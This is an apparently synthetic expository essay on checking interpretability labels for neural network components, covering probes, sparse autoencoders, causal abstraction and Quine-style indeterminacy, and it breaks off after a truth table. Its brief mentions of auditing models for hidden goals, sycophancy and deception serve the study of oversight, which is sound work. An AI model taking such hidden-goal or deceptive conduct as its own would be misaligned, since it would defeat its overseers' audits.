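# Mapping Neural Network Internals to Human Concepts: General Translation Schemes and Case-by-Case Labels

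## What a label for part of a network claims, and two ways to check it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows. Anyone with the weights can look up every number the network computes between input and output, but these numbers are unlabelled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, add the labels. They report that one part of a language model detects legal clauses, or that another stands for deception.

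Researchers disagree about how to check a label for part of a network. Many treat the label as a hypothesis about one part of one network and test it by itself. Others think a label is trustworthy only as part of a general scheme that assigns meanings to many internal states by the same rule, much as a translation manual does for the words of a foreign language.

### The parts of a network and the tools for reading them

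A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is" produce somewhat different activations, and the difference must contain whatever leads the model to output "Paris" for the first and "Berlin" for the second.

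A component is any part of the network that a researcher can label. The smallest is a neuron, a single position in one of these lists. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), gives "references to the 1980s" as a typical label. To write a label, a person or, now usually, a second language model reads the passages on which the neuron's value is highest and describes what they have in common. Researchers also label attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. One head in the survey is labeled as active when the prompt contains the phrase "come and go".

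Single neurons are hard to label. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to a mix of cats and cars. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for several concepts. This lets it encode more properties than it has neurons, but causes some interference between them. So researchers look for directions instead. The activations of 10,000 neurons mark a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a direction or unit that a researcher takes to stand for one property.

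The best-known feature, found in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, was active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that has to reproduce an activation after passing it through a middle layer in which nearly every value is zero. The researchers' largest autoencoder had 34 million units in that layer, with only about 100 active at a time, so it rewrote each activation as a sum of about 100 features from a dictionary of 34 million that included the bridge feature. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge.

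Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after it has produced them. To build a probe, they instead choose a property first and train a small classifier to read it from activations. In a case Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from the activations alone whether a given square, such as e4, held a black piece.

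Components also work together in connected sets called circuits. For example, a small language model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Feldhus and Kopf reproduce a diagram of the attention heads responsible. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

Most of this involves only observing the network as it runs. Amplifying the bridge feature was an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation during the run and observes the downstream effects. The crudest intervention is ablation, which disables a component. Activation patching is more informative, and Millière and Buckner explain it with the two capitals. The researcher runs the France prompt and stores the activations, then runs the Germany prompt and gets "Berlin". The researcher then runs the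 Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

### Three claims that one label can make

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "positive sentiment". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that such a feature may predict a text's sentiment, help someone steer the model's output towards a sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and that these claims need different tests. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding divides the claims slightly differently in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, and her division has become a common reference point. In her example, a language model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and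 a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Three things must hold for that explanation to be true.

The weakest claim is that some component responds to the property, here the part of speech. Harding expresses this in terms of information. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly for a large network, but a probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than it. A probe with low error on inputs outside its training set therefore sets a lower bound on the information h carries about Z. This is a held-out test of the same kind, because the new inputs come from the same task as the training inputs.

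The network must also use the component as a source of information about that property. An image classifier may contain a component that responds to stripes without relying on stripes to classify an image as a zebra. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) note in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* that finding out whether it does requires inputs in which the stripes have been changed. Harding instead intervenes on the activation, removing the information about the property while leaving the rest intact, and checks whether performance drops. Leaving the rest intact is hard because one activation carries information about many properties at once.

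Last, the component must be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny circuit. The circuit takes two shapes and two faces as input and decides whether the relation between the shapes, same or different, matches the relation between the faces. One internal variable is 1 when the faces have the same expression. If both faces smile but the variable is forced to 0, the circuit gives the wrong answer, provided the variable for the shapes is right. It makes sense to say that the variable misrepresented the faces, because the rest of the circuit uses its value as the answer to whether their expressions match. In the "waltzes" case, the suspicion is that a trained network got into such a state without anyone forcing the variable.

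Philosophers disagree about whether a test should include this third claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it from the list of diagnostic criteria, and Chalmers regards it as a condition that a good theory of content should satisfy, not as something that determines what a given state means. It is still the most important claim for explaining a model's mistakes.

The first claim can hold for a network that has learned nothing, even though the other two fail. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. Given only a label and passages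 with certain tokens marked, it then judged whether the marked tokens were ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, labels from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained network. Labels from a control in which every token received fresh noise scored near chance, so the scoring itself was not broken.

The labels for the random copies are true in a limited sense. Most of those features are active on one particular token or a handful of them, and a label that names the token predicts their activity. But a random copy is very bad at predicting text, so its features don't contribute to any successful performance. There is also no fact about what a feature should have done on a given input, so the feature cannot be mistaken. Heap and colleagues allow that even a random network performs a rudimentary computation, because it preserves some of its input's structure.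 On that reading, the labels describe something real but trivial. The result is weaker for small models, where the random copies scored visibly lower.

Trained networks show a milder version of the gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a model can encode linguistic properties that its main task does not require. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final layer, using only trials where the model had output the wrong answer. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. The output did not follow the available answer on those trials, though the model may well have used the same information on the trials it got right. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would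 conclude that the pond represents the word.

### Case by case, or by one scheme

On the case-by-case view, a label is a hypothesis. The researcher specifies which of the three claims it makes, and that claim determines the test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes the practice as of 2026, in which researchers test a description on positive examples not used to write it and on hard negatives, cases that look similar but should leave the feature inactive. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the obvious hard negatives are other bridges, and Chalmers reports that these can activate it. The controls also depend on the label. A feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

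This position has much in its favour. Its tests are concrete, a failed test points to a particular label, and researchers can learn about part of a network without waiting for a theory of the whole. But it lacks an agreed standard for when to stop. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) observes that researchers can validate a circuit by intervention but have no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It adds that many findings rest on small sets of examples, which makes cherry-picking easier.

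Chalmers favors a systematic approach because, he argues, even an accurate list of active concepts leaves out what people most want to know. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition is not enough, because the model could be treating it as a goal, a fact or a supposition. He wants a method that identifies whole propositions and the model's attitude to each, including propositions nobody thought of in advance. At its fullest, this method would produce a running record, which he calls thought logging. Standard probes need a new round of training for each proposition, and he counts them as partial progress. Räz takes a related view, that the concepts in a layer compete for limited space and may be compressed together, so understanding one may require examining the whole set.

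"Systematic" covers three separate demands that are easy to confuse. Generality means that one rule covers many states. Composition means that the rule's outputs combine, so anyone who can read *Australia* and *hot* can also read "Australia is hot". Held-out testing means that the rule should give correct results on states that were not used to build it.

Existing methods meet some of these demands but not others. A sparse autoencoder is general in one sense, since the same trained encoder breaks up every activation at its layer. But it outputs a list of active features without showing how they fit together, and someone still has to name each feature separately. The Othello probe for e4 can pass a test on held-out games, but it is still a rule about one square. Case-by-case labeling uses held-out tests of this kind too. The systematic position has a harder requirement, that the rule assign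 the correct content to a state for which nobody has written a label or trained a classifier.

A scheme for a single domain falls between the two positions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on small invented worlds in which people live in countries. One probe reads names from the activations, another reads countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, using a part of the activation space where connected items have matching values. The output is a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Twenty names and twenty countries allow 400 such statements, but the method does not need a separate probe for each. It is therefore compositional, and general within its domain. Chalmers calls it suggestive, though still highly regimented. Geiger and colleagues take a different intermediate approach. They match a network against a proposed algorithm for one task, so each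 label depends on its place in the algorithm and all the labels are supported or rejected together, but only for that task.

### What depends on the choice

An auditor searching a model for a hidden goal, unlike someone labelling a single component, also has to account for the components without labels, which are often the majority. Even good evidence for a thousand labels doesn't show what those components do. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, by Chalmers's account, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, with Claude itself as the judge, and only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units. Feldhus and Kopf report a far lower yield for neurons. When GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of the labels predicted their neuron's activity with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Some of that shortfall may be due to the labelling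 method, but whatever the cause, the hidden goal could be anywhere in the neurons without accurate labels.

A wrong label can be hard to detect. Räz discusses an image network, trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which researchers found a neuron for "airplane". He notes that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. Both labels fit ordinary photographs, so testing on more of them will appear to confirm the wrong one. If nothing else depends on the label, the error can last until somebody happens to test an unusual image that only one of the labels fits. In a scheme whose outputs combine, the same error would affect every statement that contains "airplane", so people would have more chances to notice it. Errors in a scheme can still go unnoticed, because people tend to judge it by its average score, which can be high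 even if the scheme misreads the one state that the auditor cares about.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Philosophers argue over whether a single state can have content apart from the system around it, and mathematical results show what a match between a network and an algorithm establishes when the map between them may take any form. Experimenters test labels and circuits by checking them against the inputs that activate them and by intervening on the network. Some use networks whose contents they already know, so they can tell whether a method gives the right answer, and others retrain sparse autoencoders to see whether they learn the same dictionary again. The most direct attempts at a general scheme are trained translators such as natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Auditors of language models apply both labels and translators to the problems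 they need to solve.

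## Philosophical arguments about interpreting one state or the whole system

Long before there were neural networks to interpret, philosophers argued about whether a single label can be justified on its own when interpreting people. Much of that argument goes back to a thought experiment about translation in W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an unknown language, with no dictionary and no bilingual to ask. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the occasion just as well, since nobody sees a rabbit without seeing a part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but the answer helps only if the linguist already knows which expression means "the same as". Someone who translates that expression as "part of the same animal as" can keep translating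 "gavagai" as "undetached part of a rabbit" and still predict every answer. The evidence therefore tests the translation manual as a whole, because an odd translation of one word can compensate for an odd translation of another.

Quine's linguist tries to work out what a speaker's words mean from behaviour alone. Donald Davidson, who named the project "radical interpretation" in a 1973 article, wanted the interpreter to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires too, from the same evidence. Suppose a woman under a clear sky utters a sentence that the interpreter translates as "it's raining". Either the translation or her belief is wrong, but the interpreter can't tell which, because working out what she means requires knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is right about most things. *Standards for Belief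 Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that this assumption covers obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, but allows the speaker to be wrong about monetary policy. The principle has to be applied to a large set of beliefs, because any particular belief may be false. Davidson went further and held that a "belief" that fits with nothing else in a person's mind isn't a belief at all.

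David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that gives the interpreter more information. The interpreter knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his beliefs, desires or meanings, and must, in the passage that Chalmers quotes, "solve for the rest". Lewis's principle of charity was also more forgiving than Davidson's, because the interpreter should attribute to Karl even the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training.

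Lewis still meant to solve for all of Karl's attitudes together. One reason to do this is that beliefs and desires explain an action only jointly. If Karl leaves home with an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade, so anyone who changes the belief in the explanation has to change the desire as well. Another reason is the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* attributes to both Davidson and Lewis, that having a belief or desire is nothing more than being interpretable in a particular way. One can accept the first reason and reject the second. Each of Karl's beliefs would then have its own content, and the rest of the system would matter only as evidence of what that content is.

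### Thought logging and the theory it needs

Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl wasn't a real-life task, because nobody has complete knowledge of a brain. Chalmers thinks researchers can come much closer with a neural network, because they can look up its weights and activations and find out what it would do under many different conditions. He wants to use these facts, together with relevant facts about the network's environment, to work out its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

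A list of active concepts can't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", and some labels may not correspond to a concept in the model. One unit in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The unit might correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour, to the concept, or to an explicit goal of flattering people.

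Chalmers illustrates the running record he hopes for with a sample thought log from a game of chess. It lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 (a subjective probability of 80%) that moving the queen to f8 will win, a new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which a network encodes in its activations, and leaving out those it only stores in its weights. He would also like the log to show which earlier attitudes led to later ones. Because "belief" and "desire" suggest a mind, he allows for less demanding versions of these attitudes, under which even a thermostat can have the goal of 70 degrees.

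Filling in such a log correctly requires a theory of which internal states have which contents, and why. Philosophers call this psychosemantics. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. The information principle says that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. The use principle says that a state represents X if it drives later processing and behaviour directed at X. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles abstract concepts better, but it often can't determine which of several contents a state has. Philosophers increasingly combine the two, though nobody has a complete theory.

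Chalmers's project needs a general theory that covers every state in a system, but such a theory could in principle interpret the states one at a time. An information theory, for example, can specify what an edge-detecting neuron represents without mentioning any other neuron. A conceptual-role theory can't do this for any state, because on that theory a state's content depends on the inferences that connect it to other states.

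He objects that current methods handle one prespecified proposition at a time. Causal tracing, for example, uses activation patching to locate facts in a model. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations at different places to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers edited that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the edit changed something narrower than a belief.

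Causal tracing requires a new and extensive set of runs for each fact, much as an ordinary probe requires new training for each proposition. Training the probe also requires knowing when the proposition is true. Compositional probes relax this limit, but so far only in small invented worlds. None of these methods will find a goal that nobody thought to look for. This is a good reason to want a general scheme, but it doesn't make a particular probe untrustworthy, since that probe may still detect its one proposition correctly.

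### Standards for one component

A researcher can test Harding's three conditions (information, use and possible misrepresentation) for one component and one property without interpreting the rest of the network. But the test still depends on more than one activation, because Harding argues that the pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task carries the information, and that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. She therefore defines the information in a single activation h(s), for input s, relative to a probe g that has learned from the pattern. The amount is −H(g(h(s))), the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, it ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives each value a probability of one half, to 0, when the probe is certain.

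Harding's statistical measure of information ignores whether the probe's prediction is right, so it allows for misrepresentation. An activation can strongly indicate "verb" when the word is a noun. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why some other notions of information would rule out misrepresentation. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is true. If a state had to carry information in this sense to represent something, no state could represent anything falsely.

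Harding's test of use requires more assumptions. The researcher has to reduce the information about the property in the form that the rest of the network decodes, but nobody knows what that form is. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the network's own decoding. An intervention a counts as removing information only if it makes every such probe g less certain, so that H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))). She suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves the full list of requirements as an open problem. The result of a test on one component therefore depends partly on assumptions about how the rest of the network decodes that component's activations.

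The conditions also depend on a task that the researcher chooses. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for Harding's practical purposes but argues that a general account of representation should avoid this dependence. Evidence for labeling a component "part of speech" when the model judges grammar doesn't show that the label holds when the model translates.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a simpler test. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it takes away or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it makes the network fail ordinary addition problems it could solve before. Freiesleben judges the evidence for labels on single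 units to be very weak by this test, because the units often respond only weakly to the concept and don't play its role in the prediction. He still thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, which they may store across many units. A neuron can therefore fail the test for "wheel" even if the network has learned the concept.

Removing a component can also make it seem less important than it was, because networks often have several ways to compute the same answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) collects examples. If researchers suppress one of the heads that copy "Mary" to the output after "John gave a drink to", backup heads in later layers compensate. The suppressed head had been copying the name, so a test that measures only the final answer would understate its role.

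Queloz and Beckmann ask when knowledge of a circuit justifies trust in a model's output. They call circuitry sound to the extent that its states correspond to the parts of a subject that matter for the task, and that the computation uses this correspondence to reach correct answers reliably. Soundness justifies trust for one type of task, in one domain, across a certain range of cases.

One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and had to suggest which other symptom to ask about. Features for her condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the experimenters inhibited the preeclampsia features, the leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of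 a rival diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think this result justifies trusting the model only for this type of diagnosis in similar cases. They draw a broader conclusion from an addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, because that model uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

This proposal can't replace tests of individual labels, because it requires an independently justified interpretation of the circuit's states. Somebody must already have shown, for example, that the preeclampsia features are labelled correctly. The proposal also rules out some inferences from labels. If a known sound circuit is inactive on a new case, another sound circuit may be producing the answer. Queloz and Beckmann call the assumption that there is no other sound circuit the localisation fallacy. An unimpressive label also doesn't show that a computation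 is unreliable. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates a total of about 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5. Each pathway looks like a crude shortcut when labelled separately, but together they give 95.

### Standards for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein think a belief has to meet further conditions. They look for an internal representation of truth, a way that a network marks statements as true or false and uses the marks to determine its output. They propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

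Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. It resembles Davidson's principle of charity but serves here as a test. The test is limited because researchers can only use questions with settled answers, where "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by most Westerners". A probe for any of these properties would score well. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that some accurate probes failed when the statements included negations.

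Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to respect logic and meaning. A model that treats "Paris is in France" as true should treat "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing either statement should not change the result. The same decoding method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should treat the claim that it is either even or odd as true. However, coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because other properties obey the same logic, including truth in some merely possible world.

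Uniformity is the closest of the four criteria to what a translation scheme has to provide. It requires the same decoding rule to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the properties of job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, since without it nobody could read a model's beliefs about new subjects. They allow that a model might track truth differently for different subjects and would then have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of truth. A uniform rule doesn't have to use one fixed direction. It could, for example, specify the right layer for each sentence, since probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. The evidence they had in 2024 weighed weakly against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between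 closely related types of statement.

The last standard, use, requires the model to treat the representation as a belief when it produces its output. In a hypothetical example, the model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If a researcher shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then picks the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Most cases are harder to judge because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs but produce different outputs.

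The tests that these standards call for differ in how much they have to cover:

| Standard | Smallest useful test | What the researcher must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | One component over many inputs | The property's true value for each input |
| Use (Harding) | One component, altered on one input | Plausible decoders, trained on many inputs |
| Possible misrepresentation (Harding) | One component with a wrong value on one input | The right value, and how the network responds to the wrong one |
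| Coactivation (Freiesleben) | One component over inputs with and without the concept | Which inputs are instances of the concept |
| Functional role (Freiesleben) | One component, removed or altered during a task | What the concept contributes to the task |
| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | One decoder over many statements | Whether each statement is true |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Two logically related statements | How the statements are related |
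| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Two subject areas | Whether the statements in each are true |
| Use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | One statement, altered during one prompt | How the belief should affect the answer |

How much of the system a researcher must examine to justify a label therefore depends on what the label means. Herrmann and Levinstein note that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties such as grammatical number. A researcher can establish that a direction encodes "plural" by studying that direction over many inputs. "The model believes that this is a test" is a stronger claim. The same representation should respond correctly when someone negates the statement or combines it with another (coherence), and the rule for reading it should work on other subjects too (uniformity). One successful probe doesn't show either. Labels such as "deception"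 are difficult because they can be read as either kind of claim. Local tests are enough if the label means that a feature is active on text about deceit, but if it means that the model intends to deceive someone, which is an attitude, the model's other beliefs and goals matter too.

### Whether there is one correct interpretation

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses Quine's problem as an objection to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything an interpreter can learn about a system, even if the interpreter assumes the system is ideally rational. There may then be no unique sequence of thoughts to recover, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation, or give up the view that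 a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it.

Quine claimed that some rival translations agree on all possible evidence. This objection goes beyond ordinary lack of evidence, as when a probe might be detecting either "true" or "believed by most Westerners". In that case, a researcher could settle the matter by finding statements on which the two differ, though such statements may be hard to find.

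Chalmers doesn't need the view abandoned in the abstract. If causal or informational relations determine what a state represents, the state can have one content even if several interpretations would make sense of the system's behaviour. This reply is strongest for states that resemble perception, where information theories work best. It is weaker for abstract concepts and for goals, which safety auditors most want to read. Chalmers himself says that use often leaves the content indeterminate in these cases.

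A researcher could also appeal to the network's internals, a kind of evidence Quine and Davidson left out. In the umbrella example, finding an active representation of rain would favour one explanation of Karl's behaviour. But someone has to label that representation first, and other labels may also fit. Similarly, theorems about maps between networks and algorithms show that a map of unrestricted form can match a network to almost any algorithm. Internal evidence therefore narrows the choice of interpretation only if there are limits on how an interpreter may read it.

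According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that when two substantially different interpretations explain a person equally well, there is no fact about which one is right, although the patterns in the person's behaviour are real. If this indeterminacy exists, a thought log could record only what all the adequate interpretations agree on. That would be enough for an audit if they all included the same dangerous goal, but of little use if they disagreed about that goal.

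Single labels can be indeterminate too, as "gavagai" was. The image neuron that might detect airplanes or only shiny tubes with bars has the same kind of rival readings, although an unusual photograph could distinguish these two. Requiring a label to combine correctly with others eliminates some rivals, but not sets of odd labels that compensate for one another, as the odd translations of "gavagai" and "the same as" did. Indeterminacy therefore limits what a general scheme can establish, but it is no reason to prefer testing labels separately.

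Externalism raises a different difficulty. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where a substance called XYZ looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. When a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth say "water", they refer to different substances. If the contents of thoughts depend on the environment in the same way, two networks with identical activations could represent different things. Any rule that takes only activations as input would give both networks the same description, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

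Chalmers offers several responses to this objection. An interpreter could include facts about the environment in the input, though it may be unclear in advance which facts matter. The log could also record only narrow content, the part that depends on internal states alone. Or it could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which loses little in explaining what the system does. Harding largely avoids the problem by choosing properties of the input itself, such as whether a word is a noun, but the problem arises again for labels about the outside world, such as "preeclampsia". The objection therefore limits what an auditor can claim using either single labels or general schemes. In most audits the loss would be small, because an auditor usually needs to predict what a model will do in its actual environment.

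### Concepts without human words

Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that our language has the words for what AI systems represent, because they assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may reflect a general concept that people still don't understand. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and had no established names, and they taught these concepts to four top grandmasters.

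Familiar words can also mislead. Researchers who find a neuron that correlates with positive and negative reviews and call it "sentiment" will tend to assume that it matches the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that the two probably differ in systematic ways. They also propose adding new words to the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers create an embedding for a new word without changing the model's weights, and people can then use the word in ordinary prompts. As a proof of concept, they made words for response length and diversity as humans understand them, and one for what the model treats as a good response.

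Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, because people often express new knowledge by combining words they already have. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. They reply that a short word makes communication practical and combines easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their concession weakens the case against general translation. If long descriptions are available, a scheme that outputs whole paragraphs could cover concepts that have no name, whereas a label of only a word or two for each feature will often be inaccurate. Chalmers allows that there may be propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them.

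Another objection is that the gap will close without new words, as larger models come to have more concepts in common with people. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once models outperform people, because those models will be doing things that nobody yet knows how to do. They don't measure how many of a language model's concepts lack a human equivalent, and their strongest examples come from board games. Even if many do, each new word names only one concept. It may make a single label more accurate, but someone has to notice the concept before naming it.

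## Mathematical results on unrestricted mappings

Philosophers ran into the problem of unrestricted mappings when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. A simple answer is that an object runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states so that whenever the program moves from one state to the next, the object does too. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost anything meets this condition. A rock in the sun passes through a long series of slightly different states. If a program goes through states A, B and A, anyone can call the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A, and by this standard the rock has run the program.

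Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter condition. The object must have separate parts that correspond to the program's variables, and the parts must affect one another as the variables do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails because changing one part would not change the others as the program requires. A neural network is a better candidate, since researchers can intervene on all of its parts. But Chalmers's condition does not specify what counts as a part, and recent results show that this choice matters a great deal.

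### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers now make this kind of condition precise with the theory of causal abstraction. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. They then look for a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a rule ω that turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

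τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, a researcher also has to divide the network's parts into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for everything the algorithm leaves out. Because trained networks spread information over many neurons, researchers recode the activations before dividing them. The recoding function, called an alignment map and written φ, works on one layer at a time and must be reversible so that no information is lost.

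The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. This is the earlier puzzle of shapes and faces, except that each of the four objects is now a list of four numbers. The proposed algorithm computes B1 (whether the first two objects are equal) and B2 (whether the last two are equal), then answers "true" if B1 and B2 match.

A researcher can test whether a small network works this way with an interchange intervention. Suppose both pairs are equal in one input, so the answer is "true", and only the first pair is equal in a second input. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and recodes the activations at one layer with φ. The researcher then replaces the first run's coordinates for B2 with those from the second run, converts the result back into ordinary activations and runs the remaining layers. The algorithm would now have B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so the network should answer "false".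 Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. The researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets. Training then adjusts φ, with the network held fixed, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers couldn't match B1 and B2 to groups of neurons in a network trained on this task, but that a match was possible after rotating the activation space. A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron activations.

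### Does a recoded circuit have the variable?

Even a small recoding can change which variables a circuit appears to contain. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the inputs a1 to a4 are single bits, and same(x, y) is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. The obvious circuit stores B1 = same(a1, a2) and B2 = same(a3, a4), and outputs same(B1, B2). Another circuit gives the same answers but stores D1 = same(a1, a2) and D2 = same(D1, same(a3, a4)). It computes D2 from the four inputs in one step and outputs it.

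No variable in this other circuit holds same(a3, a4). Yet anyone can recover it by computing same(D1, D2), as all four cases show:

| same(a1, a2) | same(a3, a4) | D1 | D2 | same(D1, D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

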